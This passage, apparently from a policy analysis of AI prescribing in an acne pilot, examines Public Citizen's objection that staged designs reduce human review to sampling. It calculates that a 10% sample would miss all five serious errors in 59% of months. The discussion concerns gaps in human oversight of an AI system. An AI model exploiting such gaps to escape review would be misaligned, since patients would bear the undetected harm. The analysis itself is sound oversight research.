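The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. How much this matters depends on how rare and visible the errors are. Suppose an AI in the third stage of the acne pilot issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them seriously wrong. Physicians who reviewed a 10% sample would miss all five in 59% of months, and would then have to rely on patients to report the harm.
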